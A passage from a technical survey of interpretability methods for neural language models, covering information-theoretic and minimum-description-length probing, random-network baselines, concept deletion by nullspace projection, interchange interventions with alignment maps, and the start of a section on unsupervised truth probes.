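where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before seeing the activation, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe gives an upper limit for it. If the probe assigns probability *q*(*t* | *r*) to the correct tag, the average of −log₂ *q*(*t* | *r*) over the data's true distribution is never smaller than *H*(*T* | *R*). For English, the uncertainty was 3.61 bits before seeing an activation from BERT. The best probe reduced it to an estimated 0.23 bits, so the activation supplies about 3.38 bits or more.

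A more accurate probe brings this estimate closer to the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however large. On this view, if a probe can learn the task from the activations, they contain the information, and there is no separate question of whether the probe "just learned the task".

By the data processing inequality, BERT's activations cannot hold more information about part of speech than the sentence does. They also hold no less, as long as no two sentences produce the same activations, because an ideal probe could then recover the sentence and tag it. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since there are countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. The sentence and its activations therefore hold the same information about part of speech, and this is also true for an untrained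 network that keeps sentences distinct. A perfect probe would measure how well English sentences determine parts of speech, rather than anything about BERT.

They also criticise the control task. It gives "love" the same tag in every sentence, although the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. A lookup table with no trained parameters would solve the task ideally, by returning the tag seen in training and guessing the most common tag for a new word. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

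The two sides also disagree about a specific error. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the larger probe often tagged "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. They suspected that it was combining clues that a linear probe would have kept apart, and so might misrepresent what ELMo encodes. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall and is therefore less likely to mislead. This answers their concern only if the aim is to measure total information, because Hewitt and Liang were worried that a probe can be more accurate by doing computation of its own.

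In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions. A control function *c* removes something from the activation, such as everything except which word it belongs to. The gain is the information lost in the process:

*G* = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*))

They estimated it in eleven languages by comparing a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. On part of speech, BERT was ahead in only five languages, and never by more than 9% of the initial uncertainty. On the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, BERT was ahead in all eleven, but its largest lead, in English, was only about 12%.

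In theory the gain cannot be negative, because removing part of an activation cannot add information. Yet the estimate for part of speech was negative in six languages, including Turkish, where it was −0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues explain that, with limited training data, the probes on BERT were further from perfect than those on fastText. So even the best probes' results in this experiment depended on how easily the probes could extract the information, as well as on how much there was. The theorem shows that total information is the wrong measure for comparing layers, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a precise definition of "ease of extraction". By then two other groups had proposed ways to measure it.

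### How many bits do the labels cost?

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to get from activations to labels. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With *K* equally likely labels, sending *n* of them without a probe takes *n* log₂ *K* bits. If both have a probe that assigns probability *p* to the correct label, sending that label takes only −log₂ *p* bits, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1.

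But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so its cost has to count too. Voita and Titov do this in two ways. The variational code adds the cost of describing the probe's weights, with fewer bits for weights that need little precision. The online code avoids sending any weights. Alice sends a small first block of labels at full price, and both train the same probe on it. She then uses that probe to send the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

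*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1 | their activations)

Here *t*₁ is the size of the first block and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on all blocks up to *i*. The code is short if the probe learns to predict well from few examples.

This distinguishes the two networks in the four-word example. Suppose the vocabulary has a thousand words, and each appears once. On the one-hot network, what the probe has learned from earlier words doesn't help it predict the next label, so every label takes a full bit and the total is 1,000 bits. On the other network, the remaining labels take almost no bits after the probe has seen a few nouns and verbs. A probe trained on all thousand words would fit them perfectly in both cases.

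Voita and Titov tested ELMo using Hewitt and Liang's data and a probe with two hidden layers. The code lengths below are for the variational code, in thousands of bits. The online code gave the same pattern.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
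| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. The embeddings don't depend on context, so the probe can't distinguish the noun "love" from the verb. It doesn't need context for the random tags, because each word always gets the same one. But the random tags needed a much longer code, because the probe had to store more. The variational method also removes units the probe doesn't need. For the first layer, the later stages of the probe were left with 55 and 35 inputs for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

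Code length was also more stable than accuracy. In eight of ten probe settings, accuracy on the embeddings was no higher for the real tags, while code length was shorter for them in all ten. Changing only the random seed could change which of ELMo's two main layers had the higher accuracy, but the difference in code length remained clear.

Code length ranks the first layer above the second, but selectivity ranks the second above the first. In the table, the code for the real tags gets slightly longer from the first layer to the second (85 to 103), while the code for the random tags gets much longer (470 to 612). Subtracting the real-tag code length from the random-tag code length would therefore also favour the second layer. The two measures disagree because selectivity credits a layer for making words hard to identify. That credit is irrelevant to how easily a probe can extract part of speech,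 and the first layer is better for that purpose. Selectivity is more useful as a warning that the probe may be relying on word identity.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained embeddings but had random weights above them. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, the online code needed 462 thousand bits to encode the labels from the embeddings, 294 thousand from the random layers and 192 thousand from ELMo's first layer. The random layers therefore achieved over 60% of the trained layer's saving over the embeddings, presumably because they mix in information from neighbouring words, which a probe can use. The two codes can rank trained and random layers differently. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for random weights than for ELMo's second layer (54.3 against 56.8 thousand bits),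 while the online code was clearly shorter for the trained layer (55 against 65 thousand).

### Information that a limited reader can use

Another reply changes the definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, consider an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory it contains as much information as the original, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To anyone else it is useless. They therefore define information relative to a predictive family 𝒱, the set of prediction methods available to the reader:

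*H*𝒱(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average of −log *f*[*x*](*y*) that any *f* in 𝒱 can achieve

*I*𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = *H*𝒱(*Y*) − *H*𝒱(*Y* | *X*)

Here *f*[*x*](*y*) is the probability that the method *f* gives to *y* after seeing *x*, and *H*𝒱(*Y*) is the lowest average without seeing *x*. Strictly, the minimum may be a limit that no single method reaches. The family 𝒱 must allow methods to ignore *x*, so that seeing *x* never raises the lowest average. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, the measure is ordinary mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues' objection applies in full. If 𝒱 contains only linear probes, the measure is how much a linear probe can learn about the concept.

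Under this definition, computation can create usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds. For example, an activation might have two independent entries, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, with the concept present when the two are equal. The activation determines the concept, so the mutual information is one bit. But neither entry alone is correlated with the concept, so the best linear probe gives the concept a probability of 50% in every case, and the usable information is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two entries, the result is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and a linear probe can extract the full bit. Usable information thus gives a precise meaning to the idea that later layers make a concept easier to extract.

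Xu and colleagues also show that usable information is easier to estimate from samples than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long vectors. If the family of probes is simple enough, the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A larger family may include better probes, but it needs more data for a reliable estimate.

Description length still depends on the researcher's choice of probe and training method, and usable information depends on the choice of 𝒱. Both approaches give researchers a way to state these choices and a quantity that can differ between layers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies usable information to comparisons between representations, and uses a conditional version that measures what a probe can get from an activation beyond what another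 variable already provides. If that variable were word identity, this measure would be close to the gain that Pimentel and colleagues estimate, but for a stated kind of probe.

### Comparison with untrained networks

Several of these experiments used random weights as a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025, turns this comparison into a significance test. The mistake in the salmon study was to test many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At a threshold of 0.05, a thousand tests on noise will produce about 50 false positives. A standard correction solves that problem, but it doesn't help when a probe really does beat guessing on a random network, because guessing is then the wrong baseline.

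The proposed test compares the trained network with *B* randomised copies. The researcher runs the whole method on each, including training a new probe, and computes

*p* = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, *p* = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. If none do, *p* = 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest value possible with 100 copies. With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold, however few copies there are.

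The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random copies.

**Sentiment in BERT.** One experiment averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe at every layer to tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes trained on random networks. The advantage over random networks tended to grow in later layers, so BERT may well make sentiment easier to decode, but by an amount this experiment was too small to establish. Comparing the probes only with guessing would have produced strong evidence of sentiment at every layer.

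**Part of speech in BERT.** The probes worked on individual words from 500 sentences. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and the differences were much smaller than when the comparison was a baseline that always gives the most common tag. A probe can still decode part of speech from the other layers, but they fail the test because much of that information is available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

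**Place coordinates in Pythia-160m.** An earlier study had trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations for their names, and had taken the results as evidence that the model has a map of the world. The researchers repeated this on Pythia-160m, a small language model, and measured *R*², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. This time the random copies kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the blocks of layers above them. In these copies, *R*² fell from about 0.45 at the embeddings to about 0.38 after the last block. In the final layers, the trained network's *R*² was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random copies.

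So the trained blocks contribute to this result, but a probe could already get much of it from the embeddings. Every random copy kept those embeddings, so we can't tell from this test how they came to support an *R*² of 0.45. Places whose names share a word, such as "San", are often in the same part of the world, which might explain part of that score. Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear predictions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information is *R*² multiplied by the total variance of the target. By this measure, random blocks reduced the usable information about location, and training the blocks prevented or reversed the loss.

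### What each baseline tests

The three experiments used two different baselines, and the conclusion depends on the baseline. The table lists the comparisons a researcher can make with the same probe.

| Baseline | What a better score than the baseline suggests |
|---|---|
| Guessing, or always giving the commonest label | The concept is decodable |
| Labels shuffled between examples | The probe found a pattern that carries over to new examples |
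| One random label for each word | Memorised word labels do not explain the whole score |
| One fixed vector for each word | The activation offers something beyond the identity of the word |
| All weights random | Training made the concept easier to decode |
| Trained embeddings, random layers above | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers random | That block contributes |
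| A checkpoint from earlier in training | Later training contributed |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating the activations at random. This tests claims about individual neurons, such as the labels that Network Dissection assigns. It would be useless for an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives exactly the same answers. A network with random weights can also serve as a baseline for sparse autoencoders and for alignment maps, which match parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm.

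A network can beat all of these baselines without using the concept, because none of them tests the network's output. Researchers measure linear decodability and then report that the network computes the concept, which the paper lists among the main sources of error in the field.

### Random labels in recent work

Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for probes in their 2026 review, and describe them as assigning random labels to inputs. They don't specify whether the label belongs to a word, as in Hewitt and Liang's design, or to a single example. A probe can memorise a random label for each word during training and reuse it in the test, but random labels for individual examples are no help on new ones, so any probe will score at chance there, however much it can memorise.

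In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used random labels to check a more complex probe. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they tested how early in that reasoning a probe could predict its final answer to multiple-choice questions. Their attention probe takes the activations for all the text so far and learns how much weight to give each position. Its average accuracy was 87.98%. A linear probe on a single position scored 31.85%, and an attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%, about the same as chance. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the attention probe reads out information already in the model rather than working out the answer itself.

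The random-label result only weakly supports that conclusion. Boppana and colleagues tested the probes on questions absent from the training set, where memorised training labels would not help. A probe that solved the questions from their wording would also fail when trained on random labels, because there would be no rule to learn. The comparison between layers is more informative. Attention probes did much worse on the early layers, which also receive the words of the question, and accuracy rose sharply at about layer 20. If the probe were solving the questions itself, it should have had some success at earlier layers, unless later layers also make the questions easier for it to solve. As a further test, Boppana and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning and made it answer at once. On the easier set of questions, these answers also predicted the final choice well from early in the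 reasoning, without any trained probe.

A control task works better when it targets a shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when transplanted. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could use position as a shortcut, and the study tests for this with two controls. In the origin control, all states at one position share a random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. In the within-position control, the real labels are shuffled among states at the same position, so a probe can still learn which positions succeed most often but not which states do. The real probes beat the within-position control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position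 alone can't explain their success.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that control tasks do not suit their experiment. They test whether language models encode how often a letter occurs in a word, such as the number of "p"s in "apple", even when the models give the wrong count. They train a separate linear probe for each letter, and no word in the training set appears in the test set. Memorising the counts for the training words would not help a probe with the test words, so in their view the problem that control tasks address cannot arise.

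They are right about whole words. Their split is a version of the "copper" test from the four-word example, and it deals with memorisation more directly than subtracting a control score would. But language models divide many words into pieces, and two different words can end in the same piece. In one of their settings, the probe receives the activation for a word's last piece, but the split separates only whole words, so the probe could learn that words ending in a certain piece tend to have two "s"s and apply this to new words. Their setting with individual pieces avoids this problem because no piece appears in both the training and test sets. Splitting by word also can't show whether training the language model made the counts decodable. Testing that would require training the same probes on the same architecture with random weights.

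## Does the model use what the probe reads, and can an intervention show it?

To find out whether a network uses a concept that a probe can decode, researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes. They may delete the concept or replace its value with the value from another input. Either way, they must first locate the concept in the activation, usually with another trained function, which can fail in much the same ways as a probe.

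### A property the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a property has the same value in every training example and so can't help the network. Their networks classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. From 392,702 such pairs, the researchers selected 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. They made similar sets in which every subject or every object is singular. For comparison, they trained the same architectures on random samples of equal size from all the pairs.

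They then froze the networks and trained probes to predict each property from a network's vector for a sentence. The probes' own data contained both values equally often, so guessing gives 50%. These are the results for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the words:

| Property | Probe accuracy if the property varied in training (%) | If it was constant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
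| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across four architectures, keeping the property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points, and in two cases it rose slightly. Memorising words can't explain the scores, because the probes' training and test sets shared none of the words that determine the property.

Much of the information came from the GloVe word vectors the networks started with, which already reflect how words occur in large amounts of text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead and trained on the full collection, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above guessing. In a further experiment with synthetic data, networks encoded a property that was random with respect to their task.

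The control was imperfect because the researchers sorted sentences with parser-based rules that agreed with the benchmark's tense labels 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. Keeping a property constant also doesn't train a network to discard information about it. The experiment shows that a probe can score high on a concept the network doesn't need, but it doesn't test whether a particular network's answers would change if the concept were missing.

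### Deleting the concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran that test on BERT, which predicts words from their context. They train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the activation, and then remove the direction the classifier uses. If *ŵ* is that direction, scaled to length one, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *ŵ*) *ŵ*

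which has no component along *ŵ*. With more than two labels the classifier has several directions, and the researchers remove them all. Then they train a fresh classifier on the altered activations, remove its directions too, and continue until a new classifier does no more than one point better than always giving the commonest label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection. Finally, they pass the altered activation to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

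Removing anything from an activation can hurt performance, so the experiment compares the result with that of removing the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT was right 94% of the time, which is high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Commonest label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards (%) | Same number of random directions (%) |
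|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe detected the start and end of phrases far better than chance, yet deleting this information did not hurt word prediction. Deleting part-of-speech information hurt it badly. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only about 0.09 in absolute value (*p* = 0.87). With so few properties, only a correlation near 0.9 would have been significant. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a property can be decodable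 without being used at that point in the network.

The deletion affected only the activation just before the prediction, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result also depends on the input. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, its accuracy was 57.7% before any deletion. Deleting information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.4.

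The comparison with random directions is less useful when the procedure removes almost everything. BERT's activation has 768 entries, so hardly anything is left after 738 deletions, and random deletions did nearly as much damage. When words were hidden, the procedure made 820 deletions for grammatical relations, which is more than the number of entries. Accuracy was then 4.67% with both the procedure and random deletions.

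Deleting a property may also remove information that merely correlates with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues attached the correct label to each altered activation and retrained the final layer. For the 45 part-of-speech tags, accuracy went back up from 12.3% to 92.7%, which suggests that the missing information was mostly part of speech. For grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 73.8%, so the deletion had removed other information too. The retraining itself may account for some of the recovery, because adding labels to intact activations in the same way raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

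### One direction is not enough

Removing only the first probe's direction doesn't show whether the network needs the concept, though researchers often conclude that it does if the output changes a lot and that it doesn't if the output hardly changes. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why neither conclusion follows, using a two-entry activation. Suppose the network stores a yes-or-no concept *y* twice, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses the first entry. Removing that entry leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one can recover *y* perfectly from the second entry. The output changes a lot if later layers use the first entry and stays the same if they use the second, even though *y* is still available in both cases.

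The experiments used three tasks in which a network must track one property of a sequence as it reads: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), the combined effect of a series of reorderings of three objects (six possible values), or how deeply the current position is nested in brackets. Jiang trained five architectures four times on each task, which gave 60 networks, and fitted a new probe to each after deleting one direction.

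In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On the bracket task, the deletion reduced the networks' task accuracy by nearly a third, but the new probes did as well as the original ones. On the other two tasks, it reduced task accuracy by between 0 and 4.9%, and a researcher could easily have taken such small drops as evidence that the networks ignored the concept.

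Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, up to 100 out of 128. The average results for a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, are below. Losses are shares of the network's accuracy above chance, so a loss of 1 means the network was reduced to guessing.

| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy of a new probe (chance) | Loss | Loss with random directions |
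|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Reorderings | 96 | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Bracket depth | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |

For parity and reorderings, the conclusion is now reversed. In nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, performance fell by 0.78 to 0.98, compared with at most 0.04 after random deletions. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions is itself destructive, so the comparison is clearer at 32 directions, where the transformer's performance fell by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions.

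By Jiang's own standard, many of these deletions are still incomplete. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and architecture, at least one of the four networks reached the limit before the probe fell to chance. In the LSTM, a recurrent architecture, a new probe could still decode parity 86% of the time after 100 deletions. The networks had by then lost 97% of their accuracy above chance, so they evidently needed the deleted directions. In one network of the Mamba architecture, a new probe was at chance after 23 deletions, but the network still solved the parity task without any loss. It may have stored parity in a form that no linear probe can decode, since the procedure removes only what linear probes find.

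The layer where a concept is easiest to decode is also a poor guide to where deleting it matters most. Jiang fine-tuned a language model, Pythia-160M, on the bracket task. The probe was most accurate at layer 11, at 98.8%, but deleting a single direction had the largest effect at layer 7, where it lowered performance by 30 points. That drop varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

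### Two pathways and three circuits

Redundancy can hide what a node does, even in a very simple system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with one input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy it, so *A* = *X* and *B* = *X*, and the output is *Y* = *A* OR *B*. Either node is enough to make *Y* equal to *X*, so a researcher who deletes only one of them sees no change in the output and might conclude that the deleted node does nothing.

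Many studies instead look for a circuit, a subset of the nodes that reproduces the output when all other nodes are set to 0. The next table compares the four possible circuits. The last two columns add an intervention that forces one node to 1 while the input is 0. An intervention on a node outside the circuit does not change the circuit's prediction.

| Circuit | *Y* when *X* = 0 | *Y* when *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, *A* forced to 1 | *X* = 0, *B* forced to 1 |
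|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* and *B*, the full system | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *A* only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *B* only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits fit the ordinary behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves two candidates, and no rule that treats *A* and *B* alike can choose between them, because swapping the two nodes leaves the system unchanged. Forcing one node to 0 or 1 rules out both one-node circuits. If *X* is 1 half the time and the researcher divides the tests equally between the unaltered system and the four possible interventions, each one-node circuit is wrong in 20% of cases and the full circuit in none. For example, the circuit with only *A* fails when *B* is forced to 1 and *X* is 0, and when *A* is forced to 0 and *X* is 1.

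More tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In this example we know which tests to add. In a large network, a second pathway may be active only for some inputs, and finding the interventions that reveal it is an open problem.

### Swapping a value between inputs

Forcing *A* to 1 is an interchange intervention because it gives *A* the value it would have had for the input *X* = 1. In an interchange intervention, a researcher replaces part of one input's activation with the same part from another input. The researcher states in advance what should happen if a hypothesis about the network's computation is right.

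Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that shows the procedure well. A network receives four items and decides whether two comparisons agree: does the first item equal the second, and does the third equal the fourth? The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One hypothesis is that the network first works out the two comparisons separately and then compares the results. Take a base input in which both pairs match, so the answer is yes, and a source input in which the first pair doesn't match. If we replace the result of the first comparison with its value from the source, the hypothesis predicts that the answer will change to no. The measure of success is

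interchange intervention accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer / all swaps tested

To make the swap, the researcher has to know which part of the activation holds the result, and the result is often spread across several entries. Suppose a network stores two values *u* and *v*, each +1 or −1, as the activation (*u* + *v*, *u* − *v*). A base input with *u* = *v* = 1 has the activation (2, 0), and a source input with *u* = *v* = −1 has (−2, 0). Replacing the base's first entry with the source's changes both values. To change only *u*, we can use the fact that half the sum of the entries is *u* and half their difference is *v*. If we convert the base activation to these coordinates, replace *u* with the source's value, and convert back, we get (0, −2), the activation the network would have for *u* = −1 and *v* = 1.

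An alignment map is a reversible function that converts an activation to such coordinates. In distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, researchers train a linear map while keeping the network frozen. They perform many swaps and adjust the map to bring the network's answers closer to those the hypothesis predicts. Because the map is trained to make the hypothesis look right, a good score on swaps may come from the map.

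### A patch that works by another route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, found that swapping a value along a direction can change a network's behaviour through a normally dormant pathway. For example, suppose a network has input *x* = +1 or −1 and activation (*x*, *x*, 0), and its output is the first entry of the activation plus twice the third. On ordinary inputs, only the first entry determines the output, because the second has no effect and the third is always zero.

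Now swap the component along the direction (0, 1, 1), which combines the two entries that do no work:

| | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base input, *x* = −1 | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| Source input, *x* = +1 | (1, 1, 0) | +1 |
| Base input after the swap | (−1, 0, 1) | +1 |

The swap changes the output to exactly the source's value in both directions, so its accuracy is 100%. The second entry supplied the information about *x*, and the swap moved it into the third entry, where it could affect the output. Swapping either entry alone does nothing, so a researcher who tried that would notice a problem. No input produces the activation (−1, 0, 1).

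In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued, according to Sutter and colleagues, that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method instead of a basic flaw, and that they depend on how causality is defined. In the invented network, changing the component along (0, 1, 1) changes the output, so the direction is a cause in one sense. But it plays no part in how the network computes its output from *x* on ordinary inputs. This matters if the aim is to explain the network's usual behaviour, though it may not if the aim is only to control it.

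### When the map can be anything

The direction in that example came from a linear map. Sutter and colleagues prove that without any restriction on the map, every algorithm that solves a task can be perfectly aligned with every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
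- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each step of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

They show that the second assumption almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights, if it calculates with exact real numbers. The third assumption can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

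The proof builds the map layer by layer. At each layer, the coordinate assigned to a step of the algorithm must give that step's value, and the spare coordinates must preserve the values of earlier steps. After any swap, the map must also return an activation from which the rest of the network produces the algorithm's answer. Since every input has its own activation, the map can convert that activation into any value that depends on the input. If a swap creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces, the map can send it to any unused activation that leads to the desired output.

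In a small invented example, a network receives two bits and outputs 1 if they differ. The algorithm first computes *v*, which is 1 if both bits are 1. It then outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1 and *v* is 0.

| Bits | Network's output | *v* | Algorithm's output if a swap reverses *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the network solves the task without computing *v*. The map assigns one coordinate to *v* and uses the others to record the input. No input produces the four combinations with *v* reversed, so the map can send the first three to unused activations for which the network outputs 0, and the last to one for which it outputs 1. Every swap then gives the predicted answer, even though the map computes *v* and the network only turns the activations selected by the map into outputs.

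The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The simplest used the neurons as they are, the second was linear, and the third was a reversible neural network of adjustable size. On the task with two comparisons, the linear map did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which suggested that the third layer no longer contained the separate results of the comparisons. With the nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. Even on networks with random weights, which cannot solve the task, the largest nonlinear maps exceeded 80% accuracy.

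They also tested language models of the Pythia family on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one inner step records whether the two names appear the second time in the same order or the reverse. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. With a nonlinear map, however, accuracy on swaps reached 100% for models of all sizes with random weights. These random networks break the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

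One of the hypothesized algorithms for the comparison task did not fit in practice. It copied the first item and then computed the answer in a single step, and its accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their nonlinear map, because other experiments indicated that the first item was present in the activation.

### What a restricted map can show

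Training an alignment map involves the same choice as training a probe: how flexible to make it. A linear map can miss a value that the network stores non-linearly, while a flexible map may compute the value itself. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to balance the two risks.

Restricted maps seem to follow what a network has learned more closely than large nonlinear ones. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the name task at about step 3,000 of its training. A large nonlinear map was almost perfect at every step, including before training began, so its score can't show when the model acquired the ability. The linear map approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and its improvement roughly followed the model's. This favours the linear map, though Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify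 the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task themselves.

Testing on new cases provides a separate check. In the main experiments, the nonlinear maps worked on sentences they had not seen in training, but accuracy on swaps was low when the researchers used different names for training and testing. The maps had learned something about particular names, much as a probe can learn that a particular word is a noun. A test set therefore has to differ from the training set in whatever the map could have memorised, which here included the names.

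If an interchange intervention with a linear map succeeds on such cases, it is better evidence that the network uses the concept than a probe's accuracy is, because the network's output has to change in a way the researcher predicted. A failure is harder to interpret. The linear map did badly at the third layer of the comparison network, either because the network had already merged the two results or because it kept them separate in a nonlinear form. The nonlinear map's success doesn't show which is true, since similar maps also did well on random weights. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear map if there is reason to believe that the network stores the concept linearly, but that reason can't be the map's own score.

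In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to avoid searching for a map by deciding before training where the concepts go. Their model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of named concepts just before its output, and each output score is an exact sum of contributions from this layer. Part of that sum comes from a component without named concepts, so the named concepts don't account for the whole output. The design guarantees that a concept's value affects the result, but whether that value matches the concept's name depends on the labels used in training, as with the concept bottlenecks in image classifiers.

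## Can a probe find what a model takes to be true without labels?

A probe trained without labels can often separate true statements from false ones, but its training objective doesn't refer to truth. The best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), only requires the probe to classify a statement and its negation in opposite ways. Many properties besides truth meet this requirement, and in experiments the probe usually finds the one that affects the activations most.

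### Why labels are a problem

An ordinary truth probe learns from statements that people have labelled true or false. When people are right, the labels fit both "this is true" and "people would call this true", so the probe could learn either. When people are wrong, which is when a truth probe would be most useful, the labels push it towards learning what people would say.

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues named this problem eliciting latent knowledge. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), they contrasted a "direct translator", which reports what a model represents internally, with a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. A high score on human labels doesn't distinguish the two. Human labels can also be inaccurate. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a gender-prediction task, chosen because pretrained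 models do it far better than people, in which the human labels were correct for only 60% of the test set.

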